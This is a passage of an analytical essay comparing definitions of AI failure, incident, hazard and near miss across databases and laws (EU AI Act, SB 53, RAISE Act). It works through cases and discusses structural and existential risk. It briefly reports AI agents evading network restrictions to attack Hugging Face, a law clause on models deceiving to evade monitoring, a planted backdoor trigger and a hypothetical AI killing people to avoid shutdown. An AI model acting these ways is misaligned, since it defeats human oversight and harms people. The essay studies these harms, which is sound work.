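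System analysis also produces requirements for components. In the warehouse, STPA would lead the firm to require an earlier report from the model, a shorter stopping distance or a lower speed. If the firm chose an earlier report and the model then missed the deadline, the model would have failed by a standard derived from analysing the whole cart. Leveson's argument is therefore compatible with component tests, as long as somebody has worked out what the components need to do together.

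A harder objection is that learned components can't always be repaired separately. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google describe a problem they call entanglement. A model combines all its inputs, so adding or changing one may alter the weights that training gives to all the rest. They summarise this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

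The problem can spread from one model to the next. Suppose the warehouse firm adds a second model to correct the first. The second model learns that when the first outputs "floor" with low confidence, the object is usually a pallet. The firm then retrains the first model, which becomes more accurate on its own test but less confident about real floor. The second model now changes many correct "floor" outputs to "pallet", and the cart works less well than before because it keeps stopping in empty aisles.

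Adding a second model as a safeguard may also help less than it seems to. McDermid and colleagues suggest examining AI guardrails for common mode failures, in which two systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a design. If a chatbot and the filter that checks it come from the same base model, an input that causes an error in one may cause an error in the other. Testing them separately could show that each is right 99% of the time without revealing that they are wrong on the same inputs.

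Entanglement makes a component harder to repair, but we can still say that it has failed. If the model labels a pallet as floor, the label is wrong whatever other models do with it. The error can therefore still count as a failure under Gao and colleagues' definition. However, the faulty component may not be the best one to change, and any change requires retesting the whole system.

Uber did something like this after the crash. It changed how its software predicted people's paths and braked, then simulated the Tempe crash with a newer version of the whole driving system. The simulated car correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and did not hit her. The simulation covered the software from detection to braking, but it could not test whether operators would watch the road. Uber therefore also put a second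 person back in the car and began monitoring the driver's attention.

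## How does a failure differ from an incident or a near miss?

If the Uber car had stopped a metre short of the woman in Tempe, its perception software would have made the same mistakes without hurting anybody. The AI Incident Database could still list the event, because it covers near harm as well as harm. The OECD would call it a hazard. Gao and colleagues would not count it as an AI failure, because their definition requires harm.

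A failure is something a component does, while an incident is an event that links an AI system to harm, so either can occur without the other. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions of these terms differ a lot in their details, partly because some help researchers collect news stories and others determine when a company must report to the government.

### Eight definitions compared

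The AI Incident Database has one of the broadest definitions of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the short version: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) quotes the editors' guidelines, whose fuller wording specifies harm to people, property or the environment.

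A similar public collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), counts a sudden event as an incident if it becomes public and causes or could cause harm. Read literally, this excludes events that never become public.

In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, property, communities or the environment, or it may be a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human, labour or intellectual property rights. The OECD defined an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". It kept its definition of an incident when it published a common reporting framework in 2025.

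Laws are narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, observe that recent laws define severe kinds of incident without defining the word "incident" itself. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for an event or malfunction that has one of four results, whether directly or indirectly:

- somebody's death, or serious harm to somebody's health
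- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models, which it calls frontier models. Its term is "critical safety incident", and it also lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
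- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes tests designed to bring out the deception. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage.

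| Definition | Must a component misbehave? | Must harm occur? | Does indirect harm count? | Does near harm count? | Who must act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database, incident | No | No | Not stated, but editors list some | Yes | Nobody |
| AIAAIC, incident | No | No | Not stated | Yes, if harm was possible | Nobody |
| OECD, incident | No | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody |
| OECD, hazard | No | No | Yes, as a possible result | Yes | Nobody |
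| EU AI Act, serious incident | No | Yes | Yes | No | Providers of high-risk systems |
| California SB 53, critical safety incident | In some clauses | In three of four clauses | Not stated | Only under the deception clause | Frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | Frontier developers |
| Gao and colleagues, AI failure | **Yes** | Yes | No | No | Nobody |

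Only Gao and colleagues require a component to misbehave in every case.

### From "implicated" to "produces"

Gao and colleagues write that they drew on the AI Incident Database for their definition, but they narrowed its wording in almost every clause.

The definition of an AI failure omits the word "alleged", which is part of the database's definition of an incident. The database's editors work mostly from news reports, lawsuits and other public statements, and can list an incident before anybody has proved what happened. An AI failure requires that the component actually misbehaved and that harm followed, which is often difficult to establish from public sources. Paeth and colleagues point out that saying an AI system caused a harm means saying the harm would not have happened without it, and sometimes nobody can know that.

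They also replaced "AI system" with "AI component". The database could therefore list the warehouse collision that happened because nobody had added up the stopping distances, although the collision was probably not an AI failure.

The biggest change is from "is implicated" to "produces unintended, incorrect, or unsafe behaviour that results in". The database's phrase still implies some causal link, and McGregor and colleagues mention a requirement that the incident would not have happened without the AI system. But a system can meet that requirement while working perfectly, for example when a criminal uses a voice generator to impersonate a company director and steal money.

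Finally, "harm or near harm" became "immediate technical harms". This excludes every near miss, as well as harm that develops slowly or through a long series of other people's decisions.

The word "technical" may make the definition wider in one respect. Gao and colleagues give system crashes as an example of an immediate technical issue. A crash that wastes a programmer's afternoon could arguably be a technical harm, but few people would report it to a database of harm to people, property or the environment. Apart from cases like this, AI failures are a subset of the database's incidents.

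### Three routes to an incident

The OECD's phrase "development, use or malfunction" lists three ways an AI system can lead to harm, and only malfunction necessarily involves a component going wrong.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces new text, images, audio or video. They include harms from development, malicious use and malfunction. In 86 incidents, a problem lay in how developers had collected or used data, for example by copying material from the internet without the consent of the people it concerned. The finished model may still work exactly as its makers hoped. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, many involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or pictures of people. Hallucination, in which a model's output presents falsehoods as facts,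 contributed to 56 and is the clearest example of malfunction.

The routes can overlap. Several incidents involved legal documents that cited false information from a language model. Li and colleagues label these both hallucination and improper use, because the model produced the falsehood and the user presented it in court without checking. The OECD can count such a case as one incident without deciding whether the hallucination or the improper use mattered more. Gao and colleagues could also count it, since the model misbehaved, though someone would have to judge whether harm that came through a lawyer's carelessness was immediate.

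The OECD's 2025 reporting framework collects some of the information needed to separate these routes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, people reporting an incident state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose from categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. They can also describe failures in the data, the model or the system. A researcher with enough completed reports could therefore separate AI failures from other incidents. By contrast, the European Commission's draft template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report.

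### What companies must report, and when

Only the EU, California and New York definitions carry a legal duty to report. Sidhu and colleagues give the EU and California deadlines below. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the 72-hour deadline when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Mondaq reported the starting date in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

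| Law | Deadline for reporting | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | 2 August 2026 in general, but the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 1 January 2026 |
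| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU dates are confusing because lawmakers changed the AI Act in July 2026, a few days before most of it was due to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

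Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the Omnibus did not postpone that chapter as a whole. On a plain reading, the duty to report serious incidents has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published the final version when FPF wrote its guide.

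According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also means that serious incident reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities when the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for the provider's system. This includes systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms or search engines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds that the Omnibus also applies Article 73's schedule and fines to these cases.

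Separate EU rules already apply to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving these models. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to incident reporting.

Many other countries have few rules of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* searched official documents from 20 jurisdictions for rules on serious incident reporting. Of its 105 records, 27 were for provisions that required or recommended some form of reporting, and 78 were for documents that contained none. The United Kingdom had 44 provisions across the four areas of AI governance in the study, but only two on serious incidents.

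Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?* that providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to EU authorities but not to the public. Researchers will therefore continue to depend on databases built mostly from news reports.

### Incidents, issues and variants

By 2022, the AI Incident Database had a backlog of reports that described a danger but no harmful event. McGregor and colleagues proposed a second category, the "issue", for an alleged harm by an AI system "that has yet to occur or be detected". They borrowed the idea from computer security, where experts record a weakness in a program separately from an attack that uses it.

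One of their examples concerns facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about the technology, but none described it misidentifying a particular Palestinian. The editors could therefore treat the reports as an issue, whereas a known misidentification would make it an incident. Somebody could also argue that the system was already harming Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, which would make it an incident even if it identified everybody correctly.

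Paeth and colleagues describe near harm as behaviour that would have hurt somebody had circumstances not prevented it, such as when Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. An issue can last for years without any such event at a particular time and place. The OECD's term "hazard" can cover both, and the database's editors plan to align their issues with it. Safety engineers usually use "hazard" for a dangerous condition, so the OECD's meaning is slightly wider because it includes events.

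In US aviation, an accident involves injury, death or substantial damage, and operators must always report it. An incident is less serious, and operators don't have to report it unless an authority tells them to. Someone who moves from aviation to AI might therefore expect an "incident" to be an event in which nobody was hurt.

*Designing escalation criteria* points out that international aviation rules require blame-free investigations of near misses, and that banking rules treat near misses as evidence about risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also note that reporting everything would create extra work for companies and for the officials who must read the reports.

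The database's third category is the variant, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already listed. If the checkpoint system misidentified 500 people, the first case would be the incident and the other 499 would be variants, so the editors would not have to write 500 separate entries. Each variant's identifier is the original incident's number followed by the variant's own number.

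A count of AI failures could be quite different from a count of incidents, because each of the 500 misidentifications could be a separate failure if it led to immediate harm. A single incident can also involve several wrong outputs, as the Tempe crash did.

Variants do not solve all the editors' problems. Paeth and colleagues describe four ambiguities that recur in the database.

The timing of an incident may be unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. It isn't clear when the algorithm became part of the decisions, or when the harm to a family that lost its children could be said to have ended. The editors could list the scandal as one incident or list a separate incident for every family.

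It may also be unclear whether similar events count as one incident. Reports on accidents involving the same model of car often lack the technical detail to show whether the causes were the same. A chatbot with millions of users can make even a rare mistake thousands of times.

Some harms spread across society without an obvious victim. YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The database lists this as an incident, though it is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed.

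The last ambiguity is that facts may be missing. The developer usually knows more than a journalist, but may not have kept the right records, and customers may have altered the system. One method of classifying causes in the database therefore marks each technical detail as "known" or "potential". A law requiring incident reports would help, but Paeth and colleagues expect some information to remain unavailable.

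### How many incidents are failures?

Estimates of how often AI itself goes wrong depend heavily on who collects the incidents and how they sort them. For *RiskNet*, the largest recent collection, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched about 683 million news records and other items and found 264,776 reports of specific AI events. They then used software to group reports of the same event, which produced 54,386 incidents.

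The number of incidents depends on how the software groups reports. Zhang and colleagues first treated reports A, B and C as one incident if A matched B and B matched C. This put more than 260,000 reports, almost the whole collection, into a single group. They then required every report in a group to match every other. In a test on 351 known incidents, this stricter method produced 476 groups, so it tends to split one incident into several. If it split the full collection at the same rate, the true number of incidents would be closer to 40,000.

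Allmendinger and colleagues compiled a smaller collection of 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, covering January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort groups of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that the monitor also includes reports that do not describe a distinct incident, such as accounts of possible weaknesses. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore checked each of the monitor's records for harm and for an AI system's contribution to it.

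The table shows the category in each collection that comes closest to a failing component.

| Collection | Incidents | Closest category | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 54,386 | Lack of capability or robustness | 19.78% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, all incidents | 9,001 | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 13% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, incidents matched to company filings | 1,901 | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 30% |
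| The same 1,901 incidents | 1,901 | "System failures" | 42% |
| Li and colleagues, generative AI only | 499 | Problems in development and evaluation | 24% |

The shares range from 13% to 42%, and Gao and colleagues report 50.3% for reliability problems. None of these categories exactly matches the definition of an AI failure.

The two rows for the 1,901 incidents cover the same incidents, so they show how much the choice of categories matters. "AI system safety" is one of seven broad areas in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a widely used list of risks. "System failures" is a group that Allmendinger and colleagues made from three of the repository's narrower types: lack of capability or robustness, false or misleading information, and security weaknesses. An incident in which a chatbot invents a fact therefore falls under "System failures" but not "AI system safety". It would probably count as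 an AI failure if the invented fact hurt somebody, so the higher figure may be closer to the definition.

The rise in the share of failures from 13% to 30% has a different cause. The 1,901 incidents all involve companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and for which the researchers had filings from before and after the event. Misuse makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of these, so failures make up a larger share. Misuse is less common in this group largely because public records often don't name the company whose AI a criminal used.

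Zhang and colleagues use much the same list of risks, so it is odd that one narrow type has a larger share in their collection than all of "AI system safety" has among the 9,001. They use different news sources and allow several labels per incident, where Allmendinger and colleagues allow one. Their labels are also less reliable, because they were assigned by a language model that scored about 0.58 in tests on this type of label, where 1 is perfect. The method is far less precise than the two decimal places in 19.78% suggest.

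Li and colleagues worked by hand, but they use the word "failure" much more broadly than Gao and colleagues do. Their "sociotechnical failure modes" include the ways users and social structures cause harm. They found problems with use in 301 of the 499 incidents and problems with development and evaluation in 118, and an incident could have both. A newspaper could accurately report from this study that most generative AI failures come from how people use the technology, but many of those cases would not be failures under Gao and colleagues' definition.

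The requirement of harm is also less strict in practice than it seems. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot convinced somebody to have their dog put down. Li and colleagues coded the decision as wrong and significantly harmful to the owner, although the report did not establish this. Their approach makes the coding more consistent, but somebody counting AI failures would have to find out whether the dog's condition justified the decision.

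### Sorting four cases

Two of these cases come from earlier in this section and the previous one, and the other two are examples Allmendinger and colleagues give from November 2024. The table shows only whether each event fits a definition, not whether the law was in force at the time or applied to the company involved.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU serious incident? | SB 53 critical safety incident? | AI failure? |
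| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber's self-driving cars run red lights and hit nobody | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | No | No | No |
| Google's Gemini chatbot tells a student to die | Incident | Incident, if distress harms health | Only if the harm to health was serious | No | Yes, if distress counts as technical harm |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident | Incident | Only if the harm to property was serious | Probably not | Yes |
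| Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80% | Incident | Incident | Probably not | No | Probably not |

The Uber case is the simplest, because the cars behaved unsafely but harmed nobody. If one had hit and injured a cyclist, the same driving would have been an AI failure, an OECD incident and, if the injury was serious, a serious incident under EU law.

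Gemini's reply was plainly unsafe, and it is hard to imagine Google intended it. Its effect on the student is still in question. Distress can follow within seconds, so the harm would be immediate, but "technical" is an awkward word for it. The EU Act requires serious harm to health, which somebody would have to establish from the student's condition afterwards, because the reply alone is not enough evidence.

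The Hugging Face breach shows how narrow SB 53 is. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company, but the breach did not kill or injure anybody, so it does not meet the clause on loss of control. The deception clause would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. They did get around OpenAI's network restrictions, but that isn't necessarily deception, though a lawyer for California might argue that it is.

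The Turkish case is the hardest to classify. The loss of readers threatened the outlets' income and the freedom of the press, so there are good grounds for calling it an incident under the OECD's definition, which includes indirect harm and harm to communities. Whether a component behaved in an unintended way depends on what Google wanted the new algorithms to do, and there may be no correct ranking to compare theirs with. Even if the algorithms made a mistake, the harm came indirectly, through millions of readers who never saw a link and then through the advertising income the outlets lost.

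## Which harms does "immediate technical harm" leave out?

Gao and colleagues require an AI failure to result in "immediate technical harm", which excludes indirect harm such as the Turkish news outlets' loss of readers. They don't define "immediate" or "technical", so what the definition leaves out depends on how we read both words.

### Three meanings of "immediate"

Harm can be immediate because it comes soon after the behaviour that causes it, because little happens in between, or because investigators can trace it to one component. All three are true when the warehouse cart's model labels a pallet as floor and the cart hits it a second later. The table gives invented cases in which not all three are true.

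| Case | Soon? | Direct? | Traceable to one component? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bank's model scores an applicant too low, and a loan officer refuses the loan that afternoon | Yes | No | Partly |
| Hundreds of trading programs react to one another's sales, and prices collapse within minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model that controls a drug pump gives slightly too much for months, and the patient's kidneys fail two years later | No | Yes | Yes |

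The refusal is only partly traceable to the model because the officer might have refused the loan anyway. The bank could compare thousands of applications and show that biased scores caused extra refusals, without knowing whether they caused this one.

Whether a harm is immediate also depends on when we start measuring. Some of Gao and colleagues' interviewees mentioned checking training data for backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. Suppose a saboteur trains the cart's model to report any box with a yellow sticker as floor. The cart works normally for a year, until it encounters a box with a yellow sticker and hits it. The collision comes a year after the sabotage but a second after the wrong report. Gao and colleagues write of behaviour that results in harm, so we should presumably measure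 from the report.

They probably use "immediate" to mean direct, since they switch freely between "immediate" and "direct" harms and contrast them with "indirect or speculative harms". But "speculative" describes how doubtful a harm is, not how directly it follows. Carbon emissions, for example, are an indirect harm but not a speculative one.

In Habli's example, learned software that steers a driverless car acts directly on the world, whereas software that advises a clinician acts indirectly, because the clinician makes the final decision. If we applied this distinction strictly to Gao and colleagues' definition, a model missing a tumour would not count as an AI failure if a doctor had trusted the model.

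A strict reading would also reward token human oversight. Gao and colleagues mention an automated system that dismissed employees without human oversight. If the company paid a manager to approve every dismissal without reading it, the harm would become indirect and no longer count as an AI failure, although the same people would lose their jobs. It would be more sensible to treat the harm as direct unless the person in between had a realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

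Tracing harm to a component is also different from deciding who is to blame. In a LessWrong discussion called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, calling a problem "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. In the trading example, investigators might be unable to name a faulty program but still blame the exchange for having no way to halt trading.

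### Is a hallucination a behaviour or a harm?

Gao and colleagues list "unreliable, hallucinated outputs" among "immediate technical issues" and later list hallucinations among "concrete, local engineering failures". A hallucination is incorrect behaviour. If it also counts as a technical harm, every false statement by a model meets both conditions, and the harm requirement doesn't exclude any of them.

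Suppose an airline's chatbot invents a generous refund policy, but the customer closes the window before reading it. This is an AI failure if a bad output counts as harm in itself. Otherwise, it is a failure only if somebody relies on the policy, for example by buying a ticket that turns out to be non-refundable.

The paper supports both readings. Gao and colleagues write that failures can lead to "direct technical harms and real-world user consequences", which suggests that technical harm happens inside the software and that consequences for people are separate. But they also count dismissals from work, which happen to people and not inside the software, among the harmful consequences in their incident data.

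"Technical" might instead describe the cause of the harm. Gao and colleagues distinguish AI failures from the wider subject of AI ethics, and say that failures concern "concrete technical vulnerabilities" that developers must prevent. A lost job would then be a technical harm if faulty software caused it. This reading seems best because it includes lost jobs and still makes harm a separate condition.

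Whether a bad output is itself a harm makes little difference when a model gives a stranger somebody's home address, since the output and the loss of privacy happen together. It matters a lot when the laser scanner stops the cart in time, because the wrong report is then an AI failure only if the output itself counts as a harm.

### What falls outside

If harm must be more than a bad output, the definition excludes latent defects, which are faults that have not hurt anybody yet. One interviewee suggested inspecting the scripts that load a downloaded model for hidden malicious code. Under this definition, a developer who prevents an AI failure by finding such code has no failure to record.

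Small harms that add up over many users are harder to classify. Another interviewee worked on speech recognition for children in several rural areas and collected more varied accents so that the software would understand them better. Suppose a similar product mishears 5% of words from city children and 15% from rural children. Each mistake delays a child by a few seconds, which hardly anyone would report as harm. But if 100,000 rural children each lose two minutes a day, the total is more than 3,300 hours every day. No single mistake shows the bias either, because the software also mishears city children, so somebody has to compare the two groups to find it.

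A system can also harm people by doing what its owner wants. Suppose the warehouse firm buys a model that sets each worker's pace to ship as many orders as possible. It succeeds, and after a year several workers have bad backs. The firm intended the pace, and the instructions were correct by its own standard. Somebody could call the instructions unsafe, but the injuries developed over months, after each worker had lifted thousands of boxes.

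Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add structural risk to the usual categories of accidents and misuse. The online essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which draws on their work, describes accidents as AI systems behaving in unintended ways and misuse as people using AI maliciously, and argues that these two categories leave out a great deal. GovAI's summary of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article gives the example of AI destabilising nuclear deterrence.

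Suppose one country trains a model that reliably finds another country's missile submarines. The second country now fears that a surprise attack could destroy its weapons before it can respond, so it puts its missiles on higher alert, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. The model works, so a programmer who examined it would find nothing to fix. The danger comes from how the model changes both governments' incentives, even if the country that built it has no plan to attack. Such incentives are seldom the only cause of harm. A war that began this way might also involve a badly maintained radar or a reckless general.

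The definition leaves out carbon emissions because they mostly don't depend on whether a model behaves well. Training and running it takes electricity either way, and a correct answer takes about as much as a wrong one of the same length. The exception is an agent that gets stuck repeating the same step. Its extra emissions do result from misbehaviour, but nobody could trace any particular damage to them.

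Gao and colleagues also exclude existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses this term for possible outcomes that would end humanity or permanently reduce its potential to thrive. The paper describes a thought experiment, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone so that nobody can switch it off.

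If this happened, it would meet Gao and colleagues' definition, because the AI's behaviour would be unintended and extremely unsafe and would directly cause the deaths. Only the word "speculative" excludes it, and that word applies to any event that hasn't happened yet, which a record of past events would leave out anyway.

### The case for a narrow definition

A narrow definition covers things people can observe. Two annotators who read a report of a collision can each look for a wrong output and an injury. To judge a model's effect on nuclear deterrence, they would have to agree on what two governments would have done without it. Gao and colleagues did not test how well annotators agree on what counts as an AI failure, but they would probably agree less if they also had to trace long chains of indirect effects.

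The definition also roughly matches what developers can change. Gao and colleagues contrast an interviewee at a large company, who must encrypt datasets before transferring them, with one in a small team that has only a verbal agreement to keep devices with sensitive data in the office. The small team could introduce encryption soon, but it has little influence over international relations. McDermid and colleagues similarly argue that analysing hazards in the setting where people will use a system makes the risks concrete and so easier to control.

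However, the definition doesn't closely match what developers can control. Harm from a pre-trained model's data can still be an AI failure, even though a downstream developer can't change that data. The same developer can reduce emissions by choosing a smaller model that uses less electricity, but harm from emissions doesn't count as an AI failure.

Keeping existential risk out of a definition for programmers also has a practical advantage. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, warn that linking AI safety too closely to existential risk may lead people who reject predictions of that risk to resist safety measures. A developer who doesn't believe in superintelligence may still be willing to test whether a chatbot invents refund policies.

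### What a narrow definition loses

People can address a harm without counting it, though the lack of a count may make the work harder to justify. If the makers of a speech recogniser report no AI failures all year, an engineer may struggle to make the case for spending a month on rural accents. But the interviewee who improved recognition for rural children, by collecting recordings with local organisations, did not need a count of AI failures to see why the work mattered.

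The loss of warnings is more serious. McDermid and colleagues discuss a safety framework from Google DeepMind in which developers argue that the number of incidents will stay below a set level. McDermid and colleagues point out that any number above zero would be highly undesirable for the gravest harms, so they suggest counting each triggering of a safeguard as an incident. Developers would then have something to measure before anyone is hurt.

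Suppose a system has three safeguards in a row, and each independently stops 99% of the dangerous outputs that reach it. Out of every 10,000 dangerous outputs, about 100 get past the first safeguard and one gets past the second. Only about one in a million gets past all three. If the second safeguard breaks, about 100 of the next 10,000 dangerous outputs will reach the third safeguard, and about one will cause harm. A team that monitors the third safeguard will soon notice that something is wrong, while a team that records only harm will have a single event, which it could easily put down to bad luck.

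Real safeguards often fail together, so the number of harmful outputs could be much higher than this calculation suggests. That makes early warnings more valuable. A few laws and databases already count some events that have not yet caused harm, but Gao and colleagues' definition gives a team no reason to count them.

### Should the definition include society?

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argue that a mainly technical approach to AI safety can't answer some critical questions. They note that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They want a sociotechnical approach, which considers AI's risks in the context of the social systems AI belongs to (Lazar, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*).

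Gao and colleagues cite this article as an example of literature that treats AI safety as a matter of existential risks such as societal collapse. This is a poor description, because Lazar and Nelson write about both current and potential dangers and object mainly to a narrow technical agenda. Their argument is more relevant to Gao and colleagues' own definition. A sociotechnical inquiry into the biased loan score would cover why the bank used the model, whether officers had time to question it, and whether rejected applicants could appeal, none of which is included in a count of component failures.

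The best reply is that even a broad inquiry needs to know what each component did. The federal investigation of the Tempe crash examined Uber's staffing and Arizona's oversight, and also reconstructed the software's classifications to a tenth of a second. A record of component failures can be part of a sociotechnical inquiry, but it is a problem if investigators stop there, as they might if their form has no space for anything else.

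Habli's position is somewhere between the two. He wants AI safety to be "expansive and specific", so that it covers social as well as physical harm but keeps the specialised methods that safety engineers have developed. This seems reasonable, though an engineer who has to keep one list of failures still has to decide which ones to include.

### Who does the definition leave out?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk may exclude researchers who approach it in other ways, mislead the public about what the field covers, and provoke resistance. Treating Gao and colleagues' definition as a definition of AI safety could likewise exclude researchers who study long-term dangers and give the public the impression that safety is only about fixing bugs.

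To support their case, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data that can cause a model to make errors. Undesirable behaviour, such as an agent modifying its own code, was the least common.

Their method probably influenced this ranking. They searched for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in research on noisy data. They did reject papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI. But they also excluded online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where some communities mainly discuss AI safety, and they ended their search in November 2023. The review is good evidence that much published safety research deals with practical problems in current systems, but it doesn't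 show how the whole field divides its effort.

Gao and colleagues have a good answer to the charge of exclusion, because they define AI failure and use "AI safety" for a larger goal. A definition of failure doesn't need to cover the concerns of everyone who works on safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also observe that some technical problems, such as resistance to adversarial attacks, matter to both near-term and long-term work. A developer who fixes such a problem because it caused an AI failure today may also reduce a more distant risk.

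### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh challenges the idea that existential risk is separate from everyday harm. The usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that an extremely capable AI would cause a sudden catastrophe. She proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous.

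Her account has four stages. First, something goes wrong locally, such as an error in one model. Second, the effects spread because other systems depend on the one that failed. Third, the effects grow, either because later systems build on the error or because the effects feed back on themselves, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, society reaches a threshold beyond which even a small shock causes an abrupt change.

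She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance is widespread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. Many of the individual events would be too small or too indirect for a list of AI failures, so someone relying on one might see little cause for alarm.

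Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes the opposite view that an existential catastrophe must be a "single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. Their views may be closer than they look, because her hypothesis also ends with a triggering event. Ord could call that trigger the decisive event and still accept that earlier harms made it possible.

A stronger reply can draw on *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which argues that each step from a local failure to an existential outcome needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could badly disrupt the economy does not show that the disruption would spread worldwide, that attempts to stop it would fail, or that humanity could never recover. People live in many different places and circumstances, and some would probably adapt even after an enormous disaster.

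Kasirzadeh's scenario illustrates how the steps might connect but doesn't show that they are likely to. She also leaves setting the critical thresholds to other work. Without those thresholds, it is hard to tell whether a given year's harms have brought society closer to collapse or whether society will recover from them.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that one kind of existential outcome could arrive gradually, without any single disaster. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI until they permanently lost meaningful influence over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki say that handing over decisions would lead to this outcome only if people also lost any realistic way of taking those decisions back.

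The accumulative hypothesis is therefore a reason to track small harms, but not yet a reason to expect them to cause extinction. Tracking them would be worthwhile even if the worst outcome were a severe recession. But a longer list of AI failures would not be enough, because the hypothesis depends on how harms interact, which a list of separate events does not record.

### Excluding a harm is not denying it

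Gao and colleagues set aside carbon emissions and superintelligence without claiming that either is unimportant. Similarly, a hospital can leave deaths from smoking out of its register of medication errors without implying that smoking is harmless.

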